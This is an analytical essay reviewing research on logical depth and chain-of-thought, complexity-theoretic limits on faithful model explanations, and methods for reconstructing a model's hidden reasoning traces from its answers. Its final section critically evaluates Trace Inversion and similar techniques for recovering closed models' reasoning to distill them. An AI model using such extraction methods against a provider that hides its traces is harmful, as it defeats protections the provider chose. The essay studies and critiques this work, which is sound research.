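Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how much work it takes to get from a question to its answer. The sum of a list of numbers has almost no complexity given the list, because a short program can add them up, but running that program still takes work. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist, introduced logical depth in the 1980s to measure this kind of work.

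Bennett's first, tentative definition of a string's depth was the running time of the shortest program that prints it. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains that this definition isn't robust, because it depends on the choice of machine. If a fast program and a slow one have nearly the same length, a small change can determine which of them is the shortest, and the depth jumps. A later version therefore considers every program within a margin of δ bits of the shortest, and takes the fastest of them:

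LD_δ(s) = the shortest running time of any program that prints s and has at most K(s) + δ bits

The margin has to be small, because with a large one, a program that contains the string and prints it would qualify, and every string would look shallow.

A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run. A random string has high complexity but little depth, because its shortest program just prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity and little depth. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once by a simple rule based on their neighbours. The rule and the starting row are easy to describe, but computing the history of the central cell over N steps takes on the order of N² operations. The paper says only that this history is "presumably" deep, because a faster program of about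 the same length is hard to rule out.

A deep, correct answer probably took a lot of work to find, either during the run or earlier, in which case the answer could have entered the training data. Depth doesn't identify the steps, though, because two different methods can take equally long.

### Logical depth and chains of thought

*Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) uses logical depth to explain when writing out steps helps a model. Some programs can derive an answer from the question and some background knowledge. The answer's relative depth is the running time of the fastest such program whose length is within δ bits of the shortest. The number of steps a model may write, T, is a rough cap on this running time.

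The main proposition, which the paper calls informal, is that a model's error rate can't fall much below the share of questions whose depth exceeds the cap. Once the cap is high enough for every question, depth no longer forces any errors. The proposition assumes that the model uses a general procedure rather than stored answers to individual questions.

The researchers tested this on sums of 4, 8, 16 or 32 whole numbers between −9 and 9, with 500 problems of each length. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with greedy decoding. It either answered directly or wrote a running total after each number. The researchers also tested it by showing it the first two or four lines of its own earlier working and telling it to answer without writing any more steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

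| Numbers to add | No steps | First 2 steps shown | First 4 steps shown | All steps written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4 | 45.8 | – | 100.0 |
| 8 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 17.5 | 85.8 |
| 16 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 57.6 |

The middle columns include only problems that the model had solved with all the steps. In the last column, an incomplete set of steps counts as a wrong answer.

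Accuracy was clearly higher when the model wrote out the steps. The paper also reports that accuracy jumps sharply when the number of steps reaches the number of additions, but its table has no results between four steps and the full number. With 28 of the 32 steps shown, the model would have had only four numbers left to add, which it could do without steps about a third of the time. Accuracy may therefore rise earlier and more gradually than the paper reports.

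The connection to logical depth is also weaker than it looks. The sum of 32 such numbers has only 577 possible values, so ten bits are enough to specify it. A program that just prints the right total may be shorter than one that adds up the list, in which case the answer would be shallow by the strict definition. The connection therefore depends heavily on the assumption about general procedures, which is meant to exclude such programs. The task also doesn't require 32 steps in sequence, because a network that added the numbers in pairs would need only five rounds. The low scores without steps may reflect what this small model has learned more than a limit imposed by depth.

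### Deleting steps

The paper introduces effective logical depth to measure how much a trace matters to the answer. A researcher deletes one step at a time from the trace and records how often a correct answer becomes wrong. The effective depth is the sum of these rates over all the steps, up to a scaling constant. If a model writes 50 steps and removing any single step never makes its answer wrong, the effective depth is zero.

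In the main deletion experiment on the sums, the researchers hid one step and everything after it, then let the model continue from there. With 32 numbers, Llama got 53.2% of the answers wrong when the cut fell in the first 15% of the steps, compared with 12.4% when it fell in the last 30%. With eight numbers, the pattern reversed, with 9.4% wrong after early cuts and 23.1% after late ones. The paper concludes that early steps matter most in long problems. But an early cut also leaves the model with more additions to redo, so the result doesn't show that the early steps were more important in themselves.

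One of the paper's control experiments is hard to reconcile with this. For sums of 32 numbers, the researchers showed the model only the first few steps and let it write as much as it liked. It was right 1.5% of the time, no better than when it had to stop there. The paper attributes this to missing intermediate results. However, the theory predicts that more steps will help, and in the main deletion experiment the model was right nearly half the time after an early cut, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

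A third experiment used 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set, with solutions written by people. Llama had to give the answer after seeing either the solution alone or the solution with the question. The researchers then removed the first three steps of each solution and measured accuracy on the problems Llama had previously got right. Without the question, accuracy stayed at 97.6% or above, counting only cases where the answer still appeared in the remaining text. With the question, it fell to 76.5% for one style of solution and 79.8% for the other.

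In the first condition, the model could copy the number from the end of the solution. When it had the question, it may have tried to solve the problem again and made mistakes because part of the working was missing. The same steps therefore hardly mattered in the first condition but did matter when the model had the question, so their effect on the answer depends on how the model uses them as well as on what they contain.

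## Must a faithful explanation be as long as the behaviour it explains?

An explanation of a model could be a general rule, short enough to read, from which anyone can work out how the model responds to any input, rather than a reproduction of a trace. Three recent papers use Kolmogorov complexity to argue that such a rule can't be both short and exact if the model's behaviour is complicated. Two of them also draw conclusions about how governments should regulate AI.

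### A simpler rule must be wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f that assigns an output to every input. An explanation is another function, g, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. The function g is simple if K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes it, is small. An explanation's error is either its largest disagreement with the model on any input or its average disagreement over the inputs that occur in practice.

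The main theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than some constant, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. If g and f never differed, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

This argument uses only the definition of K, and no facts about neural networks, training or human understanding. It works for any difference between K(g) and K(f), however small, so the constant in the theorem is unnecessary. Rao also proves that an explanation with no errors must have a complexity of exactly K(f). This too follows from the definition, because an explanation that is right on every input is the same function as the model.

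The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular model is hard to explain, because nobody can compute K(f), and the size of the weights gives only an upper limit on it. A network with billions of weights that had learned to find greatest common divisors perfectly would have a very low K(f), since Euclid's method computes the same function in a few lines of code.

Rao extends the result to average error, but the proof has a gap. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every input that occurs in practice and gives patternless answers to a million inputs that never occur. The model's complexity is about a million bits, but the rule "always yes" has an average error of zero. Rao tries to handle such cases by replacing the model's answers to the unused inputs with simpler ones, then treats the lower complexity of the result as a contradiction. It isn't one, because the result is a different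 function.

### How large the error has to be

Few people would mind an explanation that was wrong once in a billion inputs, so the size of the error matters more than its existence. Rao's general lower limit on the error is the smallest distance between one of the model's outputs and any other possible output. For yes-or-no outputs, this again means the explanation is wrong at least once. If outputs vary continuously, as probabilities do, another output can be arbitrarily close, so the limit is zero. The limit doesn't rise with the model's complexity in either case.

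A stronger theorem concerns random functions, where a coin toss decides whether the output for each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs is "yes" or "no". Rao claims that, almost certainly, every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. In the proof, the chance that one fixed explanation is right on three quarters of the inputs is at most e^(−2ⁿ/8). Rao multiplies this chance by the number of explanations within the length limit, which is about 2^(k+1) for a limit of k bits.

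That product is small only if k is below about 0.18 × 2ⁿ, so the proof doesn't cover the range in the theorem. The theorem is also false for much of that range. With n = 20, there are 1,048,576 inputs. An explanation could list the correct output for three quarters of them, which takes about 786,000 bits, and answer "yes" to the rest. It would be well within the length limit and wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. The proof does establish that explanations shorter than about 189,000 bits are wrong on at least a quarter. That is a substantial error, but a random function is a poor stand-in for a trained model because training data has patterns.

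Rao also argues that explanations get exponentially longer as a model takes more inputs. The argument covers smooth functions, whose output changes by at most L when the input moves by one unit. One can explain such a function by dividing the input space into small cells and listing one output for each. With d input numbers and a tolerated error of δ, this takes roughly (L/δ)ᵈ cells. But this shows only that an explanation of that length is enough, and a much shorter one may exist. For example, the average of 1,000 numbers is a smooth function of 1,000 inputs, and one line of code computes it exactly. The paper states a matching lower limit for every smooth function, but a function that always returns zero is a counterexample, since "always zero" explains it without error.

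These gaps matter for the paper's best-known claim, a "trilemma" for regulation. Rao argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. The proof assumes that the error becomes large as models become more complex, but the general limit it relies on doesn't grow with complexity. The trilemma still holds if a single wrong output counts as more than negligible error.

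According to Rao, regulators can restrict models to a complexity that people can follow, accept some error and set a standard for each context, or stop requiring that people can understand the explanations. Rao recommends that regulations specify how much error they allow, with stricter limits for riskier uses. This is good advice, and the simple zero-error result is enough to support it, because no developer could supply a short explanation with no errors for a sufficiently complex model. It is less clear whether any current law requires one. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain contradictory demands, but that article calls for "sufficient transparency", which allows for some error.

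### Adding the model's performance

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider models with random outputs and take into account how well the models perform. They write Q(y | x) for the probability that the model gives output y to input x. An explanation is a string of ordinary characters, and it is "completely faithful" if a fixed interpretation program can use it to compute these probabilities to any precision. Requiring this program prevents someone from numbering all possible models and offering the label "model 7" as a complete explanation.

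Faithfulness here means faithfulness to the model's behaviour, so an explanation can be completely faithful without describing any of the steps that produced an answer. Suzuki and Wang don't define interpretability and assume only that people can't understand an explanation that is too long. If no short explanation exists, then no interpretable one does either.

Their theorem applies to each input x and each possible output y. If the explanation of the model's probabilities for x takes up b bits, then:

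−log₂ Q(y | x) + b + 2 log₂(b + 1) ≥ K(y | x) + c

The first term is the total surprise of the output, which the paper calls log perplexity. The constant c can be negative, but it doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that prints y from x. The program can compute the probability of every output from the explanation, so it needs about −log₂ Q(y | x) further bits to specify y, much as in Pass's construction for traces. The combined length of the explanation and these bits therefore can't be much less than K(y | x). As before, the logarithmic term counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

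Suzuki and Wang then average over the questions and correct outputs in the environment where the model operates. The average log perplexity plus the average explanation length can't be much lower than the average complexity of the correct outputs. They call this result a quadrilemma because four things can't all be true: the environment is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short enough to understand.

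Suppose a model has memorised a telephone directory in which the numbers have no pattern. When a user asks for a page of 1,000 ten-digit numbers, the model recites it correctly every time. The surprise is close to zero and the page's complexity is about 33,000 bits, so an exact explanation of this response also needs about 33,000 bits.

Suppose the task is to produce 33,000 random coin tosses. A typical output has about the same complexity as the page, but even a perfect model gives each sequence a probability of only 2⁻³³⁰⁰⁰. The surprise then accounts for all 33,000 bits, and "every toss is fair and independent" is a short, exact explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that perplexity might cancel the whole bound in this way but maintain that it doesn't in general. The theorem therefore matters mainly when the correct outputs are complex but a model with enough knowledge can predict them.

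They also report that the complexity of the environment's probability function would not work as a substitute for the average complexity of its outputs. For example, if a coin's chance of landing heads differed from one half only after the hundredth decimal place, and the remaining digits had no pattern, the exact probability could take a million bits to describe. A model that assumed a fair coin would still perform almost perfectly and have a one-line explanation.

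### How long an explanation the theorem requires

The complexity of an answer can't be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the answer and print it. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation of one response to be much longer than the response itself. In the directory example, "the model always recites the following page", with the page attached, is a completely faithful explanation. For a 500-word answer, the required length is at most about 500 words, which takes around two minutes to read at the average speed Suzuki and Wang cite.

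Their appendix gives far larger figures. They point out that a model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation that nobody could read. Seven billion weights at 8 bits each come to 56 billion bits, and a person reading day and night reads about 4 billion bits a year, so reading them all would take 14 years. The world record for memorising π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. These figures show that the weights are not an interpretable explanation, but neither the figures nor the theorem shows that every exact explanation is anywhere near as long.

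Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as its longest explanation for a single input. This lower bound can be very weak. If the directory has 1,000 such pages and the model can recite any of them, an exact explanation of its behaviour needs about 33 million bits, but their theorem, applied to requests for single pages, shows only that it needs at least 33,000. Rao's zero-error result gives the full 33 million because it applies to the complexity of the whole function.

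They also point out that the theorem can cover a model's internal workings if we count the numbers inside the network as part of its output. The required explanation can then be much longer, since the internal state behind one token may take up tens of thousands of bits. But it would have to reproduce all those numbers, which is far more than most people want when they ask why a model gave an answer.

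Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They think regulators should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. The exception is when a simpler model is good enough to use. If a bank replaced its neural network with a small decision tree, the tree would exactly explain the bank's decisions, though the decisions might be less accurate. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the assumption that useful models have no short exact explanation. They describe a version of this as a hypothesis, since in practice nobody can compute how complex the environment is. They leave finding limits for partly faithful explanations to future work.

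### Explanations that have to stand alone

An explanation can look shorter than it is if the program that interprets it contains much of the needed information. If that program already contained the model's weights, for example, the model's name alone would be a completely faithful explanation.

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers explanations that people can run and check without access to the original model. Such an explanation usually needs more than a rule. It may need a decoder, adapters for the inputs and outputs, a selector that determines which rule applies where, and corrections for cases where the rules fail. It also needs a certificate that lets people check the result. The paper counts all of these as part of the explanation's size.

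The behaviour to be explained is a finite record of inputs and outputs. The central result is that anyone can turn an exact, verifiable package into a simulator, a program that reproduces the record. The simulator runs the whole package, including any corrections, on each input and prints the output. Since the simulator adds only a constant overhead to the package, the package can be at most that constant shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour. This is essentially the zero-error argument with a stricter account of what belongs to the explanation.

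A record of 1,000 yes-or-no outputs for a known list of inputs takes at most about 1,000 bits, even if the model that produced them has a trillion weights. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short exact package for a small set of tests.

In experiments on various models, the researchers found that explanations were much larger once they had added the missing parts. They advise people who publish explanations to report the total size, including those parts. An explanation that applies only to some inputs, or is only approximately right, saves space only if the rule for selecting those inputs, or the list of exceptions, is simple.

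### What 10,000 exceptions cost

Suppose a model answers yes or no to each of a million inputs, and a one-line rule matches it on 99% of them. To make the rule exact, someone has to add a list of the 10,000 inputs where the model gives the opposite answer.

The length of this list depends on how many sets of exceptions are possible. There are about 2⁸⁰⁷⁸⁵ ways to choose 10,000 inputs out of a million, so if the exceptions have no pattern, specifying them takes about 81,000 bits (10 kilobytes), or about 8 bits per exception. Writing out the number of each input would take 20 bits per exception, but a good code uses fewer bits because the order of the list doesn't matter.

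| Share of inputs the rule gets right | Exceptions | Bits needed to list them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 469,000 | 59 kB |
| 99% | 10,000 | 80,800 | 10 kB |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 11,400 | 1.4 kB |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1,470 | 0.2 kB |

A shorter rule doesn't reduce these figures. If the rule takes 500 bits, the exact explanation is more than 160 times as long. A complete table of outputs would take a million bits, so the rule still compresses the model's behaviour, but by a factor of about 12 rather than the 2,000 you would expect from the rule's length alone.

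If the exceptions do have a pattern, they can add almost nothing to the length of the explanation. Suppose the inputs are numbered from 0 to 999,999 and the exceptions are those whose numbers end in 00. There are again exactly 10,000 exceptions, but a few words describe them all.

An explanation also doesn't need the 10-kilobyte list of exceptions if people can still run the model. They could estimate how often the rule is wrong by comparing it with the model on 1,000 random inputs, which would typically give the error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. They could check whether a particular input is an exception by running the model on it. Including the list might not make the explanation more useful, because the exceptions have no pattern and listing them doesn't explain why any of them is an exception.

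### Reasons for a single answer

All three results concern how to reproduce a model's outputs or their probabilities, which is a different question from how the model reached an answer. Suppose a network finds greatest common divisors by factorising both numbers. Euclid's method gives the same outputs, so by Rao's definition it is a short explanation with no error, even though the network doesn't use it.

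Conversely, the reason for one answer can be short even when the model's overall behaviour is extremely complex. If a model copied a false hint, as in the triangle example, "it copied the hint" may be all someone needs to know, although this doesn't predict how the model would answer other questions.

Theorems about inputs close to a given one don't give such reasons either. Rao shows that if a smooth function can't change by more than δ within a small region, one number is enough to describe its output there to within δ. Rao also claims that the explanation stays short for larger regions, but the proof divides a larger region into parts with a different output for each and doesn't count the bits needed to store those outputs. Even in the small region, the explanation only states what the output is, such as "about 0.7".

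Some methods explain a prediction by listing features of the input that are enough to produce it. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and meets at least 38 of 100 further conditions, each of which holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others. "The applicant has a steady income" is a good explanation of an approval, because the model approves 99.4% of such applicants. An explanation that guarantees approval must also list 38 of the conditions.

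*Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* makes this point about such lists in general, which it calls certificates. A single feature can be enough for a certificate with a 1% error, while certificates with no error are usually much longer. Checking an error-free certificate without any assumptions about the model requires testing every input that fits it, and if 100 yes-or-no conditions are left unspecified, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such inputs. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that exact lists can be too long for people to understand. Researchers in that field have therefore developed approximate versions that guarantee a limit on the probability of a different prediction.

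People can't always follow a short explanation. *Explanation* (2023) proposes that an algorithm and its input explain a statement if together they are shorter than the statement. It considers a weather forecast that a program calculates from sensor data. The program and the data might count as an explanation, but nobody can trace the calculation step by step. When a bank clerk refuses a loan, by contrast, the customer is owed reasons in a language they speak. By the length test, a language model's weights and prompt would not explain a 500-word answer, because the weights are far longer than the answer.

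### The case for approximate explanations

If exact explanations are often too long to use, the alternative is to rely on ones that are partly wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can gain knowledge from such explanations, as long as they acknowledge the approximations and test the results.

Critics object that post-hoc methods only approximate the model, and that finding explanations that are both simple and exact is computationally infeasible for most models. The methods can also be unreliable in practice. SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how some models behave. Researchers also rarely have a known correct explanation to compare a method's output with.

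Oh's reply draws on a debate about whether understanding requires an explanation that is entirely true. Some philosophers think it does, and regard simplifications as merely useful tools. Others think an approximate model can provide understanding, as simplified models often seem to do in science. Large neural networks make the choice harder, because a fully accurate explanation may be impossible to grasp, and any explanation people can grasp will contain simplifications.

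Oh also relies on the view that people can be justified in trusting a reliable process even if they can't explain how it works. On this view, the reason to trust an explanation method is its record. The evidence can include the technical quality of the algorithm, the judgement of experts who use it, and its acceptance by scientific communities after scrutiny.

Suppose a model predicts a disease from blood tests, and a post-hoc method suggests that the model relies on a particular protein. Researchers could test in the laboratory whether the protein plays a part in the disease. If it does, they have learned something about the disease, even if the model does not rely on the protein.

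This defence doesn't transfer directly to a language model's reasoning. Oh limits it to predictive models in science that researchers can examine freely, and explicitly excludes generative models. Oh also separates using a model to learn about the world, which the defence covers, from explaining the model itself, where the aim is still to get the facts right. Explaining how a language model reached its answer falls into the second category.

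Explanations still have to be tested. For example, if the model copied the hint, a different hint would probably have changed its answer. Anyone who can rerun the model can check this without an exact account of everything else it does.

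## Can another model rebuild the reasoning from the answer?

Someone who can't rerun a model can still give a second model the question and the first model's final output, and have it reconstruct the reasoning in between. Most research on these reconstructions concerns distillation, in which developers train a smaller model, the student, on text from a stronger one. Students usually learn more from full reasoning traces than from answers alone, which is one reason companies hide the traces. If students learn just as much from reconstructions, hiding the traces offers little protection against distillation.

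A student model only needs sound reasoning, though, which may differ from what the first model wrote. Testing whether the reconstruction matches the original is harder.

### Reasoning written towards a known answer

Writing reasoning backwards from an answer predates hidden reasoning traces. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method for training a model on its own working. The model attempts a set of problems, and the researchers keep the working that ends in the right answer. When the model fails, they show it the right answer as a hint and ask for working that leads there, a step they call rationalisation. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes later training methods that also show the model the answer.

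Rationalisation in STaR was meant to produce a derivation good enough to learn from, not to find out how a model had reached an answer. The model had failed to solve the problem, so there was no successful trace to recover. When researchers reconstruct a hidden trace, a real trace exists, and with an open model they can compare the reconstruction with it.

### Trace Inversion

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) makes this comparison for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose traces anyone can read. Its method, Trace Inversion, trains a model to write a trace from a question and a final output. In half of the experiments, the model also receives a reasoning summary.

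The inversion model starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. To train it, the researchers ran another reasoning model, the surrogate, on 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic. The inversion model learned to predict each of the surrogate's traces from the question and the surrogate's answer. For the experiments with summaries, a separate copy of Qwen summarised the traces. The researchers then tested the inversion model on R1's answers to 10,000 different questions, comparing its output with R1's real traces.

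In the realistic version of the test, the surrogate is a much weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek made it by training a small Qwen model on R1's output, so it already wrote in R1's style. A surrogate with no connection to R1 might have produced less similar reconstructions. In another version, the surrogate is R1 itself, which gives an upper bound on the method's performance.

The real traces averaged 6,131 tokens. The table compares them with the reconstructions, with all scores in per cent.

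| How Qwen learned to write the traces | Summary | Mean length (tokens) | Token F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | No | 1,040 | 37.6 | 28.3 | 18.0 |
| Instructions only | Yes | 979 | 35.4 | 26.8 | 17.6 |
| Training on the weak model's traces | No | 5,434 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 21.7 |
| Training on the weak model's traces | Yes | 4,972 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 24.8 |
| Training on R1's traces | No | 6,021 | 57.1 | 65.4 | 28.0 |
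| Training on R1's traces | Yes | 5,767 | 64.4 | 66.8 | 29.2 |

The paper's table gives a last token F1 score of 64.4, but its text gives 58.0. The table in an earlier version also has 58.0, so the researchers probably updated the table and missed the sentence.

Token F1 measures how many tokens two texts share. Precision is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that also occur in the real trace, and recall is the share of the real trace's tokens that also occur in the reconstruction. F1 combines them:

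F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers usually report ROUGE-1 as an F1 score for single words, counting repeats. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Length accounts for some of the improvement from training. A text of about 1,000 tokens can't score much above 28% or 29% on ROUGE-1 against a trace of 6,131 tokens, even if all its words match, because most of the trace has no counterpart. The reconstructions from instructions alone came within a point of that limit. The limit is approximate because lengths vary from question to question, but nearly all the words in these short texts seem to have occurred in the real traces too. (Their token F1 is higher, perhaps because that measure counts each distinct token once.) Training made the reconstructions about five times as long, so that limit no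 longer applied. The inversion model had learned how long R1's traces are, but that isn't evidence that it recovered the steps in any particular trace.

### What shared words can show

The sentences "Split 24, not 17" and "Split 17, not 24" describe different ways to multiply 17 by 24, but they contain the same words, so their token F1 is 100%. Their ROUGE-L score, which takes word order into account, is 50%. The reconstructions' ROUGE-L scores were much lower than their F1 scores and stayed below 30% even when the inversion model had trained on R1's own traces. But a low score doesn't prove that the method was different, because two traces can describe the same method in different words.

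A reconstruction can also share many words with the real trace without recovering its reasoning. Both repeat the numbers and names in the question, and both use R1's stock phrases, such as "wait" and "let me check". The final output adds to the overlap, because in these experiments it is usually a worked solution and not just a number. One of the paper's examples asks how many terms remain after expanding (x + y + z)²⁰²⁶ + (x − y − z)²⁰²⁶. The real trace and the reconstruction both argue that a term survives only if the exponents of y and z have an even sum, but this follows from the factor (−1)^(b+c), which is already in R1's visible answer. A fairer comparison would score only the steps that are in the real trace and not in the answer.

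Zhang and colleagues also don't report how much two real traces overlap when R1 answers the same question twice. Without this baseline, a token F1 of 49% or 57% is hard to interpret. If two real traces also overlap by 57%, the reconstruction is as close to the original as a fresh run would be. The inversion model would have learned how R1 typically approaches such a question, but not what R1 did on this occasion. If two real traces overlap by 80%, the reconstruction doesn't match R1's typical approach either.

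The baseline is also roughly what an ideal reconstruction model would score. Suppose a model generated each possible trace exactly as often as R1 writes it before a given answer. Its traces as a group would be indistinguishable from R1's, but each would usually differ from the one R1 actually wrote, because many traces lead to the same answer. A model could score higher by writing an average-looking trace that shares some words with all of these traces, so a score above the baseline wouldn't prove that it had recovered the original.

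The closest published figure suggests that the baseline may be high. *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling* (2025) measured repetition in traces that a 7-billion-weight distilled version of R1 wrote for competition mathematics. Across two traces, more than 90% of pairs of adjacent tokens occurred at least twice. Across 16 traces, the figure was up to 97% for pairs and 80% for runs of four tokens. These counts include repetition within a single trace, so they can't be compared directly with an F1 score.

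Two reasoning traces can be highly similar overall but differ in their steps. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared traces that models wrote in different languages for questions they answered identically. In all 21 language pairs, the traces could look alike overall but differ in their steps or the order of those steps. This also happened between two English traces.

The training loss could provide a better measure. The inversion model is trained to reduce −log p(trace | question, answer), which is high when the model assigns the real trace a low probability. Researchers could train one model to predict traces from the question and answer, and another from the question alone, then compare their average loss on new traces. The difference would estimate how many bits the answer reveals about the trace, which is the quantity that the entropy bound limits. The estimate would be rough,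 because neither model would predict traces perfectly. It would also cover only the text of the trace, which may not show how R1 reached its answer.

### The habits of a particular model

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating what the final output contributes in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*. They collected reasoning traces and final responses from four families of open models (DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen) and had other models write alternative traces for each response afterwards. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prefer the real trace to the alternatives.

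To test it, they gave the trained model the same problem with each of two responses, such as one from DeepSeek and one from Kimi. They used only pairs of responses with the same final answer. An AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, saw the two reconstructions without labels and chose the one more similar to DeepSeek's real trace. If the response made no difference, the judge would pick the reconstruction from DeepSeek's own response 50% of the time, counting a tie as half.

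The actual rates were between 57% and 65% for the four families. For MiMo, a family left out of the training, the rate was 61%. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave lower rates of 55% to 58%, and the two judges agreed on about 70% of the comparisons.

This is reasonable evidence that a full response reveals more about the trace than the bare answer does, though it is less clear what. The judge considered phrasing and notation as well as the solution strategy, and a model that writes formal answers may also write formal traces. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't identify which cues mattered or demonstrate recovery of the model's reasoning.

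The test also compares responses from different models, so the reconstruction model might recognise how DeepSeek usually writes and solves problems without learning anything about the particular run. This would add little for an investigator who already knew that DeepSeek had written the answer and had read some of its other traces. To find out whether the model can identify the steps of a single run from the response, the researchers would have to repeat the test with a second DeepSeek response in place of Kimi's.

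### Details without evidence

A reconstruction has to fill in whatever the answer leaves open, and its text doesn't show which details were filled in and which the answer supports. In one Trace Inversion example, a platoon has two soldiers left over when it is divided into groups of 7 or 12. The problem is to find how many soldiers must join so that neither division leaves anyone over, and the answer is 82. Partway through, the reconstruction tries a platoon of 86, calculates 84 − 86 = −2, rejects the result and starts again.

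The summary and the answer in this example contain no such mistake. The inversion model had learned from real traces that reasoning models often make small mistakes and correct them, so it added one. To a reader, it looks like a mistake the original model made.

*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose format supplies some of this detail. A second model receives a question and a closed model's answer, then writes a first-person account in five stages, from identifying the task to verifying the result. A third model removes unwanted material. Because the format always includes a verification stage, finding one in the account is no evidence that the original model checked anything. If the account is shorter than the answer, the system prompts for a longer one, which Wang and colleagues warn can encourage padding.

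They treat the accounts as proxies for the hidden reasoning and say that exact recovery is "neither required nor claimed". They call the accounts "auditable", meaning that each one is organised, makes sense by itself and doesn't give the answer before deriving it. They add that an account can meet these conditions and still be a rationalisation.

They tested the whole system on one mathematics problem, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the closed model. The system produced an account of 1,297 tokens, which shows that the software works from start to finish. They had no real trace to compare it with, and they left it to a later study to test whether students learn from such accounts.

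RECAST argues for starting from the answer because doing so rules out any reasoning that leads to a different one. This is true, but the answer often rules out very little. In the 17 × 24 example, all four routes lead to 408.

### What students learn from reconstructions

Zhang and colleagues treat student accuracy as their main result and the overlap scores as a secondary check. The next table shows results from the earlier version of the paper for one student, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The inversion model had trained on the weak surrogate's traces. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

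| What the student trained on | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 |
| The weak surrogate's traces | 63.2 | 19.7 |
| Reconstructions made without summaries | 66.4 | 29.7 |
| Reconstructions made with summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 |
| R1's real traces | 79.8 | 44.8 |

The reconstructions were better training material than R1's answers or the surrogate's own traces, but training on them barely changed the student's score on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues think that Qwen's developers had already optimised the model for that benchmark, and that most further training therefore makes it worse.

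They also tried the method on GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on reconstructions, compared with 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. But the inversion model here had learned from R1's traces, and a Llama student trained directly on those traces scored 64.4%. Much of the gain may therefore come from R1's reasoning and not from anything recovered from GPT-5.4 mini. The closed model's answers did seem to help when the surrogate was weak. On JEEBench, Qwen scored 31.6% with reconstructions and 19.7% with the surrogate's own traces. One likely reason is that the answers supplied correct solutions to problems the surrogate couldn't solve.

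Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the GPT-5.4 mini reconstructions with the real traces. Zhang and colleagues say the reconstructions don't need to match the real traces to train the student.

Zhang and colleagues report that training on reconstructions sometimes works better than training on the real traces. They suggest this is because real traces contain backtracking and dead ends, while reconstructions usually move straight towards the answer. In the earlier version's results for R1, the only example is a score of 44.9% with reconstructions against 44.8% with real traces, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

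Shen and colleagues found larger differences. They trained a student model with 1.5 billion weights on real or reconstructed traces for responses from DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiMo, and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. The student did better with reconstructions than with real traces in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With DeepSeek's responses, for example, it solved 33.2% of the MATH-500 problems after training on reconstructions and 23.0% after training on real traces. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

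The student scored about 23% with DeepSeek's real traces, so perfect copies would have given about the same score. The extra ten points must come from differences between the reconstructions and the originals, or from chance. A student's improvement therefore can't be evidence that a reconstruction is accurate, and a higher score than the real traces give suggests that it isn't an exact copy.

Dead ends in the real traces may be part of the explanation, although the platoon example shows that reconstructions can contain false starts too. The reconstruction model, which is small and belongs to the same Qwen family as the student, may also write in a way that is easier for the student to learn. Researchers could test the first explanation by deleting the dead ends from real traces and training a student on what remains.

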